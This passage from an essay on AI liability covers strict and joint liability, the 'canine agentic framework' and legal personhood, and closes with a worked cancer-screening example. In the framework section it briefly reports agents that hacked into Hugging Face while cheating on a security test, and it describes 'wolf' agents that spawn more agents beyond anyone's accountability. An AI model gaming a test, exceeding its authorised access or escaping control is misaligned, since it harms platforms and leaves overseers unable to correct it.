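Under strict liability, a victim can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. Goetze notes that it often applies to dangerous activities such as using explosives, and sometimes to damage done by livestock. Compulsory insurance makes sure there is money to pay the claim. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible.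 The victim doesn't have to find out whether a sensor or the software failed.

Insurance works less well if nobody knows how often a new system will fail, because the insurer can't set a sensible price. Insurance can also make companies careless unless their premiums rise with their accidents. No ordinary policy could cover a catastrophe that harmed millions of people.

Joint liability makes each of several parties liable for the whole loss. Suppose a victim loses $90,000, and a court finds the developer 60% at fault, the company using the system 30% and a data supplier 10%. If the developer is bankrupt and each party owes only its own share, the victim gets $36,000. Under joint liability, the victim can collect all $90,000 from the company that used the system, which can then try to recover the supplier's share. The usual complaint about the rule is that this company pays for the developer's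 mistakes. But the company also has a strong incentive to find out what everyone else did, which could help with the problem of many hands. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, allows joint liability when several companies are liable for the same damage.

Sometimes existing law already holds the right company liable. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities" and rejected the defence that users could check them for themselves.

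Google runs the search engine that published those summaries. A developer is harder to hold liable when another company has built the developer's model into its own product. The developer can blame that company's instructions, and the victim has no contract with the developer and little evidence about how it trained the model. California's AB 316 removes only the excuse that the AI acted alone. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, December 2026) warns that essential gaps remain in legal liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) also argues for changing the law to make AI companies answer for their systems' behavior and for catastrophic risks.

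### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting AI systems roughly as medieval English law sorted animals. As Farrar describes it, their "canine agentic framework" classifies systems by how risky they are and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them.

| | Someone can be held accountable | Nobody clearly can |
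|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian, such as a city's business chatbot: the owner corrects mistakes and compensates people | Fox, such as an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed: people mostly tolerate it |
| Higher risk | Pit bull, such as software that ranks emergency patients: the owner is liable and faces closer regulation | Wolf, such as agents that earn money and create more agents: existing law may reach nobody |

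The scheme is useful because it matches the response to the problem. Medieval people, for example, tolerated foxes but set out to eliminate wolves. Requiring insurance and regular inspections makes sense for a pit bull. With a wolf, there may be nobody to insure or inspect, so people have to prevent it from existing or stop it.

Some of the examples are hard to classify. MyCity counts as a Pomeranian, but an employee whose boss believed its advice about sexual harassment could have lost their job. Farrar compares the wolves to OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a security test. Those agents surprised their creators, but anyone could find out who had created them, so they seem more like pit bulls that got loose. If such systems counted as wolves, a company could escape liability by losing control of its system,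 even though losing control is one of the main things it should have to explain.

### What compensation leaves out

Suppose a hospital removes a healthy part of a patient's lung because of a mistaken automated diagnosis, and its insurer pays $200,000. The patient still doesn't know why the hospital trusted the software, whether anyone checked the result, or whether the software is still making the same mistake. In Kun's terms, the payment may be a sanction, but nobody has given the patient information or discussed the mistake with them. Goetze says that strict liability "solves the wrong problem", partly because it doesn't settle how we should judge or respond to the person who has to pay.

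Strict liability may even make it harder to get an explanation. When a patient sues for carelessness, the hospital's conduct is the central issue, so its emails and test results are important evidence. If the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness, a court may never need to see them. The insurer may also offer a quick settlement on condition that the patient doesn't talk about it. A legislature could prevent this by requiring whoever used the system to give the victim a written account of what went wrong, whether or not the insurer has paid.

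### Making the AI a legal person

A country could give an AI system limited legal personality, letting it make contracts and be sued but not vote. This would be most useful for ownerless agents, which leave victims with no human to sue. Leibo and colleagues compare legal personality to property, which is a bundle of rights that people can separate, so that a tenant, for example, can live on land but can't sell it. They also use the Whanganui River to show that legal personality can be a practical tool. New Zealand made the river a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious.

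The main objection to making an automated system a legal person is that its developers could use this status to avoid liability. If a company sets up a trading agent as a separate legal person with $10,000 and the agent causes $1 million in losses, victims who can sue only the agent recover 1% of their losses. The company also has an excuse not to explain what happened, since officially the agent caused the losses. Goetze makes a related point about blaming computers. On this view, retraining a harmful system is like retraining a dangerous dog, and it leaves open what the developers should answer for.

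A law could require the agent to carry insurance while keeping its developer and owner liable. That would remove most of the liability shield, but if victims can sue the owner and collect from an insurer, it is unclear what the agent's legal personality adds.

Some American states deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024 with one that also covers land, plants and bodies of water. These laws keep developers in those states from avoiding responsibility by claiming that an agent is a separate legal person. They don't help people harmed by an agent that has no owner, but a legislature could still let courts freeze an agent's money or shut down its servers without making it a legal person.

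### Accepting the gap

Accepting a gap makes most sense when the harm is small, or when the only way to fill the gap is to pick a scapegoat. A gap in blame is the easiest kind to accept, because if everyone was careful, the victims lose little by having nobody to punish. They lose much more if nobody will pay their medical bills or tell them what happened. Da Silva therefore finds no-fault compensation for medical AI plausible, so that a society that benefits from the technology also shares its costs.

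Whoever accepts the gap is usually not the person it harms, so someone should at least have to explain that decision.

### A cancer test that nobody answers for

Da Silva adapts a case from Matthias in which software diagnoses lung cancer where there are no specialists. Its developers did everything they could to prevent missed cancers, but much less to prevent false alarms. In one version, they each built a part of it in a shared garage without forming a company or any other group that could answer for it. To add some figures, suppose clinics use it to test 10,000 people a year, of whom 100 have cancer. It finds 98 of the cancers but also wrongly diagnoses 495 healthy people, some of whom then have needless operations. The clinics say they only follow the software, and the developers say they only built parts of it.

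Refusing to use the software would spare the 495 people but leave 98 cancers undetected. A short delay is easier to defend if the clinics use it to arrange something better.

They could narrow the software's task to recommending a scan, and have a distant specialist decide on treatment. About five out of six people the software flags are healthy. If the scans clear 450 of these 495 healthy people a year, only 45 are still at risk of needless treatment. The specialist also has the power to stop a mistake, which nobody had before.

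Next, someone has to answer for what happened. The director can explain why the clinics adopted the software, and the developers can explain why they accepted so many false alarms. Neither would be a scapegoat, since both had a real choice. The director should answer first, because patients can reach the clinics most easily.

Compulsory insurance could pay the patients. If wrongly diagnosed people received $2,000 on average, compensation under the original arrangement would cost $990,000 a year, or $99 per person tested. With the scans, compensating the remaining 45 would cost $90,000, or $9 per person tested. Joint liability would be a useful backup if the clinics let their policy lapse, but without insurance it could ruin whichever developer had savings. Making the software a legal person would add nothing, because patients can already find the director, the developers and the insurer.

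Each year, 450 people would still spend a few anxious weeks waiting for a scan to clear them, and the software would miss two cancers. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame for this harm, and the clinics could reasonably accept that. But they should tell people before the test how often it is wrong, and the director should be willing to meet the two patients whose cancer it missed.
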